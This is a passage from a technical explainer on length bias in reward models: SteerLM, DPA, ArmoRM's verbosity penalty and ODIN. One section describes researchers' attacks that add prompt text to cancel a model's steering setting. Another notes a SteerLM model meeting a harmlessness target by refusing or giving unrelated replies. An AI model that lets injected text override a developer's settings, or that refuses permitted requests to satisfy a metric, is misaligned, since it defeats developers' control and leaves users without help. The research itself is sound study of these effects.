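Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for the fact that some responses turn up in the sample more often than others. After rescaling both sets of weights to add up to 1 over the ten responses (written $\tilde w_i$ and $\tilde b_i$), the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$-\sum_i (\tilde w_i - \tilde b_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)$$

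Here $\tilde w_i$ is the target share of response $i$ and $\tilde b_i$ is its current share. The policy starts as a copy of $Q'$, so each response begins with a share of 0.1. If a response's target share is 0.3, training raises its probability with a strength of 0.2, and if the target is 0.02, training lowers its probability with a strength of 0.08. The updates stop when the current shares match the target shares.

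The weights can be erratic, because the probability of a whole response is a product over hundreds of tokens. If the ratio $P(y_i \mid x)/Q'(y_i \mid a, x)$ is 1% higher per token for one response than for another, then over 300 tokens its weight becomes about 20 times as large. That would outweigh the factor of twelve for getting the verbosity right. The method also requires more models than the original. NVIDIA's user guide for SteerLM 2.0 lists an ordinary fine-tuned model and an original SteerLM model as prerequisites, and the method also needs the reward model.

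### Why the default verbosity dropped from 4 to 2

The default verbosity setting in 2023 was 4, which meant very long responses, although the annotation guidelines treat a 2 as adequate. This setting worked because the responses in the training data were short. Open Assistant's responses averaged 396 characters, and annotators rated the verbosity of HelpSteer's responses at only 1.53 on average.

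HelpSteer2's responses are more complex than HelpSteer's and about three times as long. Wang and colleagues found that setting verbosity and complexity to 2 now produced better responses than setting both to 4, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence kept at 4. The effect of a setting therefore depends on the rated responses as well as the written scale, so a developer who retrains the reward model on new ratings may have to choose the defaults again.

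In principle, SteerLM 2.0 should train on many combinations of attributes. Wang and colleagues sampled responses for only one, their new default, because they mainly wanted a good general assistant. Their experiment therefore tests how well the method optimizes a single setting, but not whether a user could still adjust verbosity afterwards.

### SteerLM against DPO and PPO

The HelpSteer2 paper compares several ways of training Llama 3 70B using the new ratings. DPO and PPO started from a model fine-tuned on Daring Anteater, a collection of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations. SteerLM used the same conversations, labeled by the reward model.

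The researchers measured general helpfulness with MT Bench (now judged by GPT-4 Turbo), the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and Arena Hard. Arena Hard consists of difficult prompts, over half of them coding problems that require specialist knowledge. TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives more probability to true answers than to false ones. Length is again the mean number of characters in MT Bench responses.

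| Policy | MT Bench | Length | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 1,514 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 8.04 | 1,532 | 30.70 | 41.8 | 0.632 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 1,492 | 29.17 | 42.5 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 1,497 | 33.17 | 39.9 | 0.563 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 1,444 | 31.10 | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first iteration | 8.24 | 1,523 | 31.10 | 38.8 | 0.591 |
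| SteerLM 2.0, second iteration | 8.28 | 1,472 | 29.93 | 39.1 | 0.591 |

The MT Bench score rose by 0.32 from ordinary fine-tuning to the second iteration of SteerLM 2.0, while responses became about 3% shorter, so longer responses can't explain the gain. But over the same steps, the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.94 points and the Arena Hard score barely changed. SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench, PPO on AlpacaEval, and iterative DPO on Arena Hard and TruthfulQA.

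Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the prompts. MT Bench questions often contain several requirements, such as summarizing a story in three bullet points without using verbs. SteerLM 2.0 learns from ten similar responses that differ in small ways, which may teach a model to meet every requirement. AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple, so style and a suitable amount of detail matter more. DPO learned from pairs chosen by helpfulness, which almost coincides with correctness in HelpSteer2, and it did best where correct answers matter most. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

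Much of the disagreement could also be noise. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.4 points, so a difference of 2.94 is only about 1.5 standard errors if the errors are independent. Both policies answered the same prompts, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The MT Bench gain totals 51 points across 160 responses, which GPT-4 Turbo scored from 1 to 10. The researchers also used MT Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep, which tends to inflate scores on that test more than on the others.

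Differences in the judge's preferences probably don't explain the gap between the benchmarks, since versions of GPT-4 Turbo judge both MT Bench and AlpacaEval. The length correction probably doesn't either, because the lengths differ so little. The gap could still come from chance, from different prompts, or from the format, since MT Bench scores single responses and AlpacaEval compares pairs. The results support the claim that training a policy toward a verbosity of 2 need not make its responses longer or obviously worse. They don't establish that SteerLM 2.0 makes a model more helpful in general, or that it beats DPO or PPO.

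Conditioning made a much larger difference when the training data varied more in quality. When trained only on Open Assistant conversations, the same base model scored 6.75 on MT Bench with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.44 with SteerLM. The length-controlled win rate rose from 13.94 to 20.87, and Arena Hard from 9.8 to 19.2. Responses also grew from 676 to 1,001 characters, but a judge's preference for longer responses should not by itself raise a length-controlled win rate this much. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant's responses, which vary in quality, so the labels help the model tell good examples from bad. The labels help less with Daring Anteater because nearly all its responses are good.

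### Choosing an exchange rate instead of a level

A user might ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and the lowest verbosity. Such a summary may not exist, in which case SteerLM's training gives the model no example to follow. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) raised this objection and proposed Directional Preference Alignment (DPA). The group behind the paper is separate from NVIDIA's and includes several of ArmoRM's developers.

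In DPA, the user specifies a direction $d = (d_1, d_2)$ of length 1 in place of target ratings. The policy learns to maximize

$$R(x, d, y) = d_1\, r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + d_2\, r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)$$

Wang and colleagues saw no need to reward verbosity, since helpful responses already tend to be verbose. They sampled directions uniformly between $(1, 0)$, which puts all the weight on helpfulness, and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which weights helpfulness and brevity equally.

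Dividing by $d_1$ doesn't change the ranking of responses, and it turns the formula into $r_{\text{help}} - \lambda r_{\text{verb}}$ with $\lambda = -d_2/d_1$. DPA therefore uses the usual method of subtracting a weighted verbosity score, but lets each user pick a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.75.

With DPA, some response scores highest for every direction and prompt, so no request is impossible. The preferred length also depends on the prompt. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the short and long responses both rated 4 for helpfulness, with verbosity ratings of 0 and 3. Subtracting verbosity times a $\lambda$ of 0.75 from helpfulness gives them scores of 4 and 1.75, so the short one is preferred. For jump-starting a car, the incomplete response (helpfulness 2, verbosity 1) scores 1.25 and the complete one (helpfulness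 4, verbosity 3) scores 1.75, so the longer one is preferred. A SteerLM request for a verbosity of 1 would push toward the short response in both cases. The drawback of DPA is that users can't tell in advance how long a response will be.

If the helpfulness score contains a length bonus of $c$ per point of verbosity, a user's $\lambda$ acts like $\lambda - c$. Users who find the responses wordy can compensate by choosing a larger $\lambda$, even if they don't know about the bias, but it remains in full for users who leave the setting at pure helpfulness.

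To train the policy, Wang and colleagues built a reward model from Mistral 7B. Its training labels were HelpSteer's ratings for verbosity and the average of four UltraFeedback ratings for helpfulness, all rescaled to 0–100. For each prompt, they drew five directions, generated 16 responses per direction, and kept the one with the highest $R$. They then fine-tuned the model on the selected responses, with the direction written into the system prompt, and repeated the cycle four times. A SteerLM model generated the responses for the first round because an ordinary fine-tuned model can't follow a requested preference.

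DPA was tested on 2,000 held-out prompts by varying the direction and plotting average helpfulness against average verbosity. From the first round onward, it gave more helpfulness for the same verbosity than ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and SteerLM, and each further round improved this trade-off.

This comparison favors DPA because the reward model that selected its training responses also measured the outcome. DPO never trained against that reward model, and the SteerLM baseline had no repeated rounds of selection. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rank responses differently, and that fitting one closely doesn't guarantee a high score from the other. The advantage over SteerLM is therefore better supported than the advantage over DPO.

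*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to mix helpfulness and verbosity by combining changes to a language model's weights, and it uses the DPA reward model to score the generated responses in part of its evaluation. Any length bias in the reward model's helpfulness score would make the longer responses look better than they are.

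### When the training data link the attributes

An exchange rate between attributes avoids impossible requests, but a user who sets attributes separately needs each setting to change only its own attribute. In the training data, however, the attributes tend to be correlated. HelpSteer's ratings for helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of about 0.26, so helpful responses are more often long than short, and a request for `helpfulness:4` may also make the response longer.

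In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues retrained Llama 2 several times, leaving out one label each time. Without the verbosity label, responses averaged 1,022 characters, which was 171 fewer than with all the labels but still 69% more than the 604 from ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the added length therefore came from requesting high values of the other attributes. When they left out the helpfulness label but kept verbosity at 4, responses became 107 characters shorter, so requesting helpfulness evidently added length even when verbosity had its own setting.

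The verbosity label still seems to have been useful. Without it, the MT Bench score dropped from 7.54 to 7.07, a larger fall than for any other attribute except correctness. Shorter responses may not fully explain the drop, even if the judge preferred longer ones, because a version without the Open Assistant labels also averaged 1,022 characters but scored 7.36. One explanation is that the model can attribute differences in length to the verbosity label, which makes the other labels cleaner signals of quality. However, these are single training runs, and the gap between 7.07 and 7.36 is modest.

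More varied data would make the settings more independent. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is only 0.06, so short helpful responses and long unhelpful ones should both be easier to find. In principle, SteerLM 2.0 also handles unusual requests better, because the Beta distribution gives nearly every rating some probability. Its training favors whichever of the ten sampled responses comes closest to the request, which helps little if all ten are far from it.

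### Later tests of SteerLM-style conditioning

Other researchers have since rebuilt SteerLM as a baseline for their own methods, and it performed worse in their tests than in NVIDIA's. None of these tests measured verbosity, but they show how a model behaves when a request combines several attributes.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to be both helpful and harmless. Its method, ALT, puts a phrase such as "Harmless and very helpful" in front of the prompt. Its version of SteerLM gave the same information as numbers, such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`. GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned the labels in both cases. ALT increased the number of responses in the best category by 49%. SteerLM didn't improve the share of helpful responses over the starting model, and it made the model less harmful by making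 it less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or replying with something unrelated.

A refusal satisfies one half of the request by failing the other. The same could happen with verbosity, since the easiest way to shorten a response is to leave out content. The experiment is limited evidence against SteerLM because the model was small, the implementation differed from NVIDIA's, and GPT-3.5 Turbo both labeled the training data and defined success.

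The same paper reports one result on length, from an experiment in summarizing Reddit posts. A model conditioned on quality words such as "Excellent" wrote summaries averaging 46 tokens, compared with 68 for PPO, and GPT-4 preferred each about equally often. But Abadal Lloret and colleagues had limited summaries to 64 tokens during training and discarded any that reached the limit, partly to counter GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries. The limit may explain the shorter summaries as well as the conditioning does.

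In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how strongly a model follows its settings and whether text in the prompt can override them. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate encoder that receives a list of features of the upcoming text. The part of the model that generates text can read from the encoder, but the text can't change the encoder's contents. For comparison, they fine-tuned one copy of Pythia 2.8B, a model of similar size, to follow a SteerLM-style list of features and levels written into the prompt, and another copy to follow a plain instruction.

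The features were topics and other concepts, and a language model judged how clearly each response expressed the requested one. The model that followed plain instructions expressed the concepts more strongly than the model with the separate encoder, which expressed them more strongly than the SteerLM-style model. Like the result for ALT, this suggests that numeric labels may control a model's output less effectively than ordinary words, at least in models of around three billion parameters.

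Castillo and colleagues then searched for text that would cancel the setting when added to the prompt. In an automated search with access only to the model's replies, the SteerLM-style model kept 73% of its concept score, the plain-instruction model 85%, and the encoder model 92%. When the attacker could use the model's internals to optimize artificial input tokens, the two fine-tuned models kept between 33% and 42%, compared with at least 81% for the encoder model. The encoder model was pretrained on more text, but the encoder had the same advantage in smaller models trained on identical data.

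For verbosity, this weakness matters mainly when the developer and the user want different things. A user who sets verbosity to 1 and then asks for a detailed essay probably wants the essay, so the model should follow the request. But a developer who sets a low verbosity to limit costs or fit a small screen needs the model to follow the setting, and a label in the prompt gives only partial assurance of that.

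## How ArmoRM removes verbosity from its other objectives

SteerLM and DPA let the user decide how long a response should be, but they don't remove any length bias from the helpfulness score. Several of DPA's developers later built ArmoRM, which corrects the scores. ArmoRM predicts scores for 19 attributes, which its developers call objectives. It subtracts some of the predicted verbosity score from each objective's score, then combines the results with weights that depend on the prompt.

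### Nineteen heads on a frozen model

ArmoRM starts from a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B. Wang and colleagues kept everything below its head, called the backbone, and froze it. They then ran each training response through the backbone once, saved the hidden state, and fitted 19 new heads with an ordinary linear regression solver on a CPU. The ratings came from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives |
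|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
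| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a language model acting as judge |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction-following) |

In a May 2024 blog post, Wang, Xiong and colleagues explain how they merged the datasets. They rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1. Each example has ratings for only a few of the 19 objectives, so they left the missing ones out of the loss. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate helpfulness, but the team kept the two as separate objectives because people gave the HelpSteer ratings and GPT-4 gave the UltraFeedback ratings, under different instructions.

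Because ArmoRM's backbone is frozen, the verbosity ratings can't make the helpfulness head less sensitive to length. NVIDIA hoped to get that effect by training its heads and backbone together. If ArmoRM's hidden states mix length with quality, training the heads can't change those states. Such mixing is likely because the hidden states come from a model trained on preference pairs.

The verbosity head was also trained only on HelpSteer, a limited dataset in which a single annotator rated each response and the responses averaged about 500 characters.

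### Why the weights can't remove verbosity by themselves

ArmoRM's weights $g_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. Without a correction, the covariance of the combined score with verbosity $v$ would be

$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_i g_i r_i,\; v\Big) = \sum_i g_i \operatorname{Cov}(r_i, v)$$

for fixed weights. Wang and colleagues report that most of the objectives correlate highly with verbosity. If all the covariances on the right are positive, no choice of non-negative weights can bring the sum to zero. Suppose one objective rises by 0.3 per unit of verbosity and another by 0.1. Any mixture of the two rises by at least 0.1, and giving verbosity itself some weight only makes this worse. NVIDIA's weights could be negative, so its formula could cancel the rise by giving verbosity −0.4.

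Wang and colleagues fix the subtraction before they train the weights, so the preference data has less influence on whether the model rewards verbosity. They could also have allowed negative weights, but they learn the weights from preference pairs, and if the preferred responses tend to be longer, training might well have given verbosity a positive weight.

### Setting the penalties

Each objective gets its own penalty coefficient $\lambda_i$:

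$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Here $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is the output of the HelpSteer verbosity head. The team chose $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ and $r_{\text{verbose}}$ have a Spearman correlation of zero on UltraFeedback.

There is a formula for $\lambda_i$ with Pearson correlation, but with Spearman correlation a developer has to search for the value. The search is easy because raising $\lambda_i$ can only lower the correlation. Whenever a higher $\lambda_i$ changes the order of two responses, it moves the more verbose one below the less verbose one. The developer can try a value, then raise it if the correlation is still positive or lower it if the correlation is negative.

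Every objective is a linear function of the same hidden state, so the penalty amounts to changing each head's weights from $w_i$ to $w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbose}}$. Applying the penalty requires no further training of the backbone or the heads.

It isn't entirely clear how the team calculated the correlation they set to zero. The blog post defines the condition as an expected correlation over the reference data, which could mean an average of correlations computed separately for each prompt. The June 2024 paper uses a single correlation over the dataset, which reads more naturally as one computed across all prompts together. The two calculations can give quite different penalties.

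The paper also doesn't report the correlations or the penalties, so "highly correlated" is hard to interpret. In the HelpSteer ratings, helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of only 0.26. Predictions can correlate more strongly than the ratings they were fitted to, because they leave out the random errors of individual annotators. Length and quality may also be more closely linked in UltraFeedback's responses and GPT-4's ratings than in HelpSteer. If the correlations really are high, the penalty changes the objectives substantially. An objective that correlated with verbosity at 0.7 would have a correlation of only 0.71 with its original version after the penalty, whether the part removed was bias or real quality.

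### The gating network

The weights come from a small gating network, an arrangement the team calls a mixture of experts. Its input is the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The backbone processes text from left to right, so this state doesn't depend on the response, and ArmoRM already computes it when scoring a response. The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and 19 outputs, which a softmax turns into positive weights that add up to 1.

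With the backbone, heads and penalties all fixed, Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on roughly a million preference pairs from ten datasets. If $R$ is the combined score, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))\big)$$

The factor $\beta$ magnifies small differences between scores. Each objective runs from 0 to 1, and the weighted average for a good response might be only 0.05 higher than for a bad one. Without $\beta$, the logistic function would convert that gap into a 51% probability that the good response wins. With $\beta$ at its starting value of 100, the probability is 99%. Training then adjusts $\beta$ along with the network.

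The weights are constant for any given prompt, so the score is a linear function of the response's hidden state, as in a Bradley-Terry model. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, ArmoRM can use a different linear function for each prompt. For example, it can put more weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous response, and more on the objectives related to helpfulness when the prompt is a maths question.

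### A request for synonyms

Wang and colleagues work through one example in the released model's documentation. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a bare list of nine words that includes "Stunning" twice and two adverbs that don't belong.

The released model stores the penalties in a 19-by-19 transformation matrix. The matrix has ones on its diagonal, which pass each objective through unchanged, and the values $-\lambda_i$ in the row for verbosity. For verbosity itself, the rule gives $\lambda = 1$, since nothing short of complete cancellation removes a score's correlation with itself. Multiplying out, every other objective keeps the weight that the gating network gave it, and verbosity ends with the coefficient

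$$c_{\text{verbose}} = -\sum_{i \neq \text{verbose}} \lambda_i\, g_i$$

As an invented example, suppose the gating network gives weights of 0.5 to instruction-following, 0.3 to honesty and 0.2 to verbosity, and the verbosity penalties are 0.2 for instruction-following and 0.1 for honesty. Verbosity's own 0.2 cancels out. The other two objectives contribute −0.10 (0.5 × 0.2) and −0.03 (0.3 × 0.1), so verbosity has a net weight of −0.13, even though the gating network gave it a positive weight.

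In the documentation's example, the three coefficients furthest from zero are:

| Objective | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The objectives' penalties, weighted by how much the network relied on each objective, added up to 0.109. This slope is fairly small for scores that supposedly track verbosity closely. A small slope is compatible with close tracking if predicted verbosity varies much more from response to response than the other predictions do.

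One point on HelpSteer's 0–4 scale corresponds to 0.2 on ArmoRM's internal scale. A response to this prompt that was two points more verbose would therefore lose about 0.043 from its score. Instruction-following alone would have to rise by 0.55, more than half its range, to offset that loss. In practice, several objectives would rise together, and the penalties are meant to be just large enough to cancel that shared rise on UltraFeedback.

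Surprisingly, code complexity has the largest coefficient, when equal weights for all 19 objectives would be about 0.05 each. The prompt has nothing to do with code, and the code-complexity head was trained only on responses to programming tasks, so its output for a list of synonyms has no obvious meaning. But the gating network does not use the objectives' names. It weights the heads in whatever combination best separates preferred from rejected responses, and a head trained on code may happen to detect something useful about lists of words. Many of the objectives also overlap, so quite different weights would produce nearly the same ranking.

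This is awkward for a model whose developers promised that people could see why it gave a score. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of reward models, says that ArmoRM's interpretability is limited to its predefined objectives. The synonym example suggests that even a predefined objective may not mean what its name implies on a prompt far from the training data. The verbosity coefficient is easier to understand because it comes from a rule. But the coefficients alone don't give the share of a score difference due to verbosity, which also depends on how much each predicted objective differs between the two responses.

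The documentation also compares the five HelpSteer predictions with the annotator's ratings. The model predicted 2.78 for helpfulness and 2.86 for correctness, both of which the annotator rated 3. Its verbosity prediction was further off, at 1.30 against a rating of 2. One example is weak evidence of the head's accuracy, and the single annotator may have been wrong.

### What zero correlation guarantees

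ArmoRM's combined score can still correlate with verbosity on the reference data, because its penalties don't use Pearson correlation and its weights aren't fixed. With Pearson correlation, every $r_i'$ would have zero covariance with verbosity on that data, and so would any fixed-weight sum of them.

Spearman correlation doesn't add up in the same way, because it depends on ranks. In this example, two objectives each have a Spearman correlation of exactly zero with verbosity, and their average has a correlation of 1:

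| Verbosity | Objective A | Objective B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

A case this extreme is possible with only four responses. In a large dataset whose scores are close to jointly normal, zero Spearman correlation also means nearly zero Pearson correlation, so the problem mostly disappears and is probably the least serious of ArmoRM's difficulties.

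The prompt-dependent weights are more worrying. Suppose half the prompts are essay requests and half are factual questions, with the same average scores and the same spread of verbosity. After the penalty, objective A still rises with verbosity on essays but falls with it on factual questions, and objective B does the reverse. Each has zero correlation overall. Now let the gating network favor A on essays and B on factual questions:

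| | Essay requests | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of A on verbosity | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Slope of B on verbosity | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Weight on A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight on B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Slope of the combined score | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The score now rewards verbosity on both kinds of prompt, although neither objective does so overall.

Training could push the network toward weights like these. It is trained on preference pairs after the penalties are set, and in each of the three datasets Singhal's team examined, the preferred response was usually the longer one. If an objective still favors verbose responses on some kind of prompt, giving it more weight there helps to predict the labels. The network doesn't take the response as input, so it can't reward length directly, but it can give more weight to objectives that do. Nobody seems to have checked how far this happens in ArmoRM.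 A simple check would be to compute the correlation between the final score and verbosity across UltraFeedback, then again within each prompt's responses.

Such a check on UltraFeedback would not cover other data. As a policy trains, its responses may become longer than most of the HelpSteer responses used to train the verbosity head. If the head's predictions level off for very long responses, so does the penalty, and the policy can add text without increasing it.

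The penalty also works on predicted verbosity instead of length. If a score correlates with length at $\rho_{r\ell}$ and with predicted verbosity at $\rho_{rv}$, and the latter two correlate with each other at $\rho_{v\ell}$, then subtracting verbosity to reach zero Pearson correlation leaves a correlation with length of

$$\frac{\rho_{r\ell} - \rho_{rv}\,\rho_{v\ell}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{rv}^2}}$$

If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with both predicted verbosity and length, and predicted verbosity has a correlation of 0.7 with length, the adjusted score still has a correlation of about 0.17 with length. A poor verbosity head would leave a higher correlation.

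Measuring verbosity instead of raw length can be an advantage. A good verbosity head would not penalize a requested 1,000-word essay more heavily than a short answer to a simple question, but a penalty on raw length would. It is unclear whether ArmoRM's head makes this distinction reliably, and HelpSteer's short responses gave it few long essays to learn from.

### Results on RewardBench

ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it came out. The June 2024 paper compares it with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone but includes no ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. The appendix covers only the datasets and how the team prepared them. The version that Wang and colleagues published at EMNLP in November 2024 adds one ablation, which replaces the gating network with a single set of learned weights for all prompts.

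| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry backbone | ArmoRM with fixed weights | ArmoRM with gating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |

With the older test sets excluded, the full ArmoRM averages 90.8%, between NVIDIA's two HelpSteer2 models (88.8% and 92.0%), which are many times larger.

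Comparing ArmoRM with its backbone doesn't isolate the effect of the verbosity penalty, because the two also differ in the rating data, regression heads, extra preference pairs and gating network. ArmoRM scored 11.7 points (about 53 pairs) higher on Chat Hard, where surface polish often misleads reward models, and 2.5 points (about nine pairs) lower on Chat, where the better response usually has the style of a strong model. The penalty might have caused both changes by reducing the model's preference for verbose responses.

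The penalty is an unlikely explanation, because the fixed-weights model has the same penalized objectives as the full model, yet it scores 2.8 points below the backbone on Chat Hard and the same as the backbone on Chat. Both the gain on Chat Hard and the loss on Chat appear only when the gating network is added. The penalty might still help the fixed-weights model, which could have scored even lower without it, or it might matter only in combination with the gating network. The published results can't rule out either possibility, but they contain no positive evidence that removing verbosity improved accuracy.

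The missing experiment would be to train the model with and without the penalty, using both fixed weights and a gating network, then test all four versions on pairs that deliberately vary in length. This would take very little work or compute. The hidden states need to be computed only once, replacing the transformation matrix with an identity matrix turns the penalty off, and the original team trained the gating network on a single GPU. RLHFlow, the project that hosts ArmoRM, published the training code in September 2024.

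Newer models have overtaken ArmoRM on general accuracy. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports that ArmoRM scores 66.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a Skywork model of the same size. ArmoRM's lowest domain score on the benchmark is 41.9%, for precise instruction following.

### Probing the released model

Researchers still study ArmoRM, partly because its weights are public and its design is unusual. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines social bias in five reward models, including ArmoRM. The probe most relevant to length is in Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models.

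One of its tools gives a reward model two responses that differ in a single superficial feature and records the difference in score. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and a positive value means that the version with more of the feature scores higher on average. In the length test, the two responses have the same content, but one is three to four times as long.

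| Feature | ArmoRM | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.02 | −1.13 | 3 |
| Markdown formatting | +0.91 | −0.95 | 2 |
| Confident tone | +2.40 | −2.08 | 2 |

The effect of −0.02 is close to zero, as expected if the penalty works. But with only three pairs, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to +2.5, so ArmoRM could still strongly prefer or strongly dislike long responses. Nadaf warns that the built-in tests are too small for statistical claims and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature. The other two effects were measured on even fewer pairs. If they held up in a larger test, they would suggest that ArmoRM's correction doesn't extend to other kinds of surface polish, as expected from a penalty that targets only verbosity.

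Nadaf also estimated a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to verbosity and computed its cosine similarity with each model's reward direction. The similarity was 0.323 for the Skywork model and −0.052 for ArmoRM, where verbosity was the only one of six concepts with a negative value.

The penalty can't explain this figure. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library takes the plain average of its 19 heads, before the penalty and without the gating network. The figure therefore describes the uncorrected objectives, including the verbosity head itself. If anything, it seems at odds with the claim that most objectives correlate highly with verbosity. Both can be true, because a correlation between scores also depends on which features occur together in real responses, while a cosine between directions does not.

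The same approximation affects another of Nadaf's conclusions. The difference between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size at earlier and more variable layers in ArmoRM than in the Skywork model. Nadaf takes this as a sign of the prompt-dependent gating network, but the measurement excludes that network, so the cause must lie in the backbone or in the averaging of the heads. The library can also return all 19 directions separately, so a researcher could apply the penalties to each and repeat the analysis.

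### Policies trained with ArmoRM

Developers have often used ArmoRM to label training pairs for policies. The best-known case is *SimPO* (2024), which introduces a method related to DPO. *SimPO* first ranked its policies' responses with a different reward model. In July 2024 it switched to ArmoRM for Llama-3-Instruct and reported significantly better results. It also used ArmoRM in its Gemma 2 experiments.

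A SimPO policy is a poor test of ArmoRM's penalty, however, because SimPO itself controls length. It scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens, whereas DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response. With the earlier labels, the Llama policy's responses on AlpacaEval averaged 1,920 characters before training, 1,825 after SimPO, 1,883 after DPO, and 2,166 after CPO, another relative of DPO. With the same reward model, the choice of training method thus changed the average length by more than 300 characters.

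Removing the averaging inside SimPO also had mixed effects on length. Responses from a policy based on Mistral's pretrained model grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters, but those from a policy based on Mistral's instruction-tuned model shrank from 2,193 to 2,067. The length-controlled win rate fell sharply in both cases. Measuring ArmoRM's effect on length would require changing only the reward model while keeping the method and starting model fixed.

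*PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, comes closer to that. With 10,000 examples, it compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and evaluates the resulting policies on AlpacaEval:

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 29.85 | 30.05 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 31.01 | 30.32 |

Correcting for length hardly changes either result, so longer responses don't seem to explain either policy's win rate. But the Skywork model, which has no explicit verbosity penalty, does just as well by this measure. The differences between the two rows are also smaller than the usual standard error on AlpacaEval, which is a little over one point.

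Some researchers use ArmoRM's objectives separately, which may remove the verbosity penalty. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy on equally weighted pairs of objectives, and names honesty, verbosity and safety as examples. It takes these from the model's first stage, before the transformation matrix. The policy is therefore rewarded for being verbose if the pair includes verbosity, and otherwise still trains on objectives that, according to ArmoRM's developers, mostly rise with verbosity. A developer who wants the corrected objectives has to apply the matrix first.

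## Training one head for length and one for quality

ArmoRM's penalty depends on a verbosity head trained on limited ratings. *ODIN* instead uses token counts, which are exact and require no ratings, to train a Bradley-Terry reward model with two heads, one for length and one for quality. Developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

### How the loss divides the reward

Both heads are linear layers on the same hidden state. If $r_Q$ is the quality score and $r_L$ the length score, their sum has to explain the preferences:

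$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_L(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss doesn't determine which head learns what, because anything added to one head and subtracted from the other leaves the sum unchanged. A second loss settles the division. With $\ell$ for the number of tokens and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation over a training batch, it is

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

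It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score has no correlation with it.

A third term, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward a right angle. Even when $W_Q W_L^{\top}$ is zero, the two scores can have a large covariance, $W_Q \Sigma W_L^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. But the backbone trains along with the heads, so it can learn to place length and quality in separate directions.

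A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms but be useless. To prevent this, the researchers apply weight normalization, which divides each head's weight vector by its norm. They give each extra term a coefficient of 1 in the total loss.

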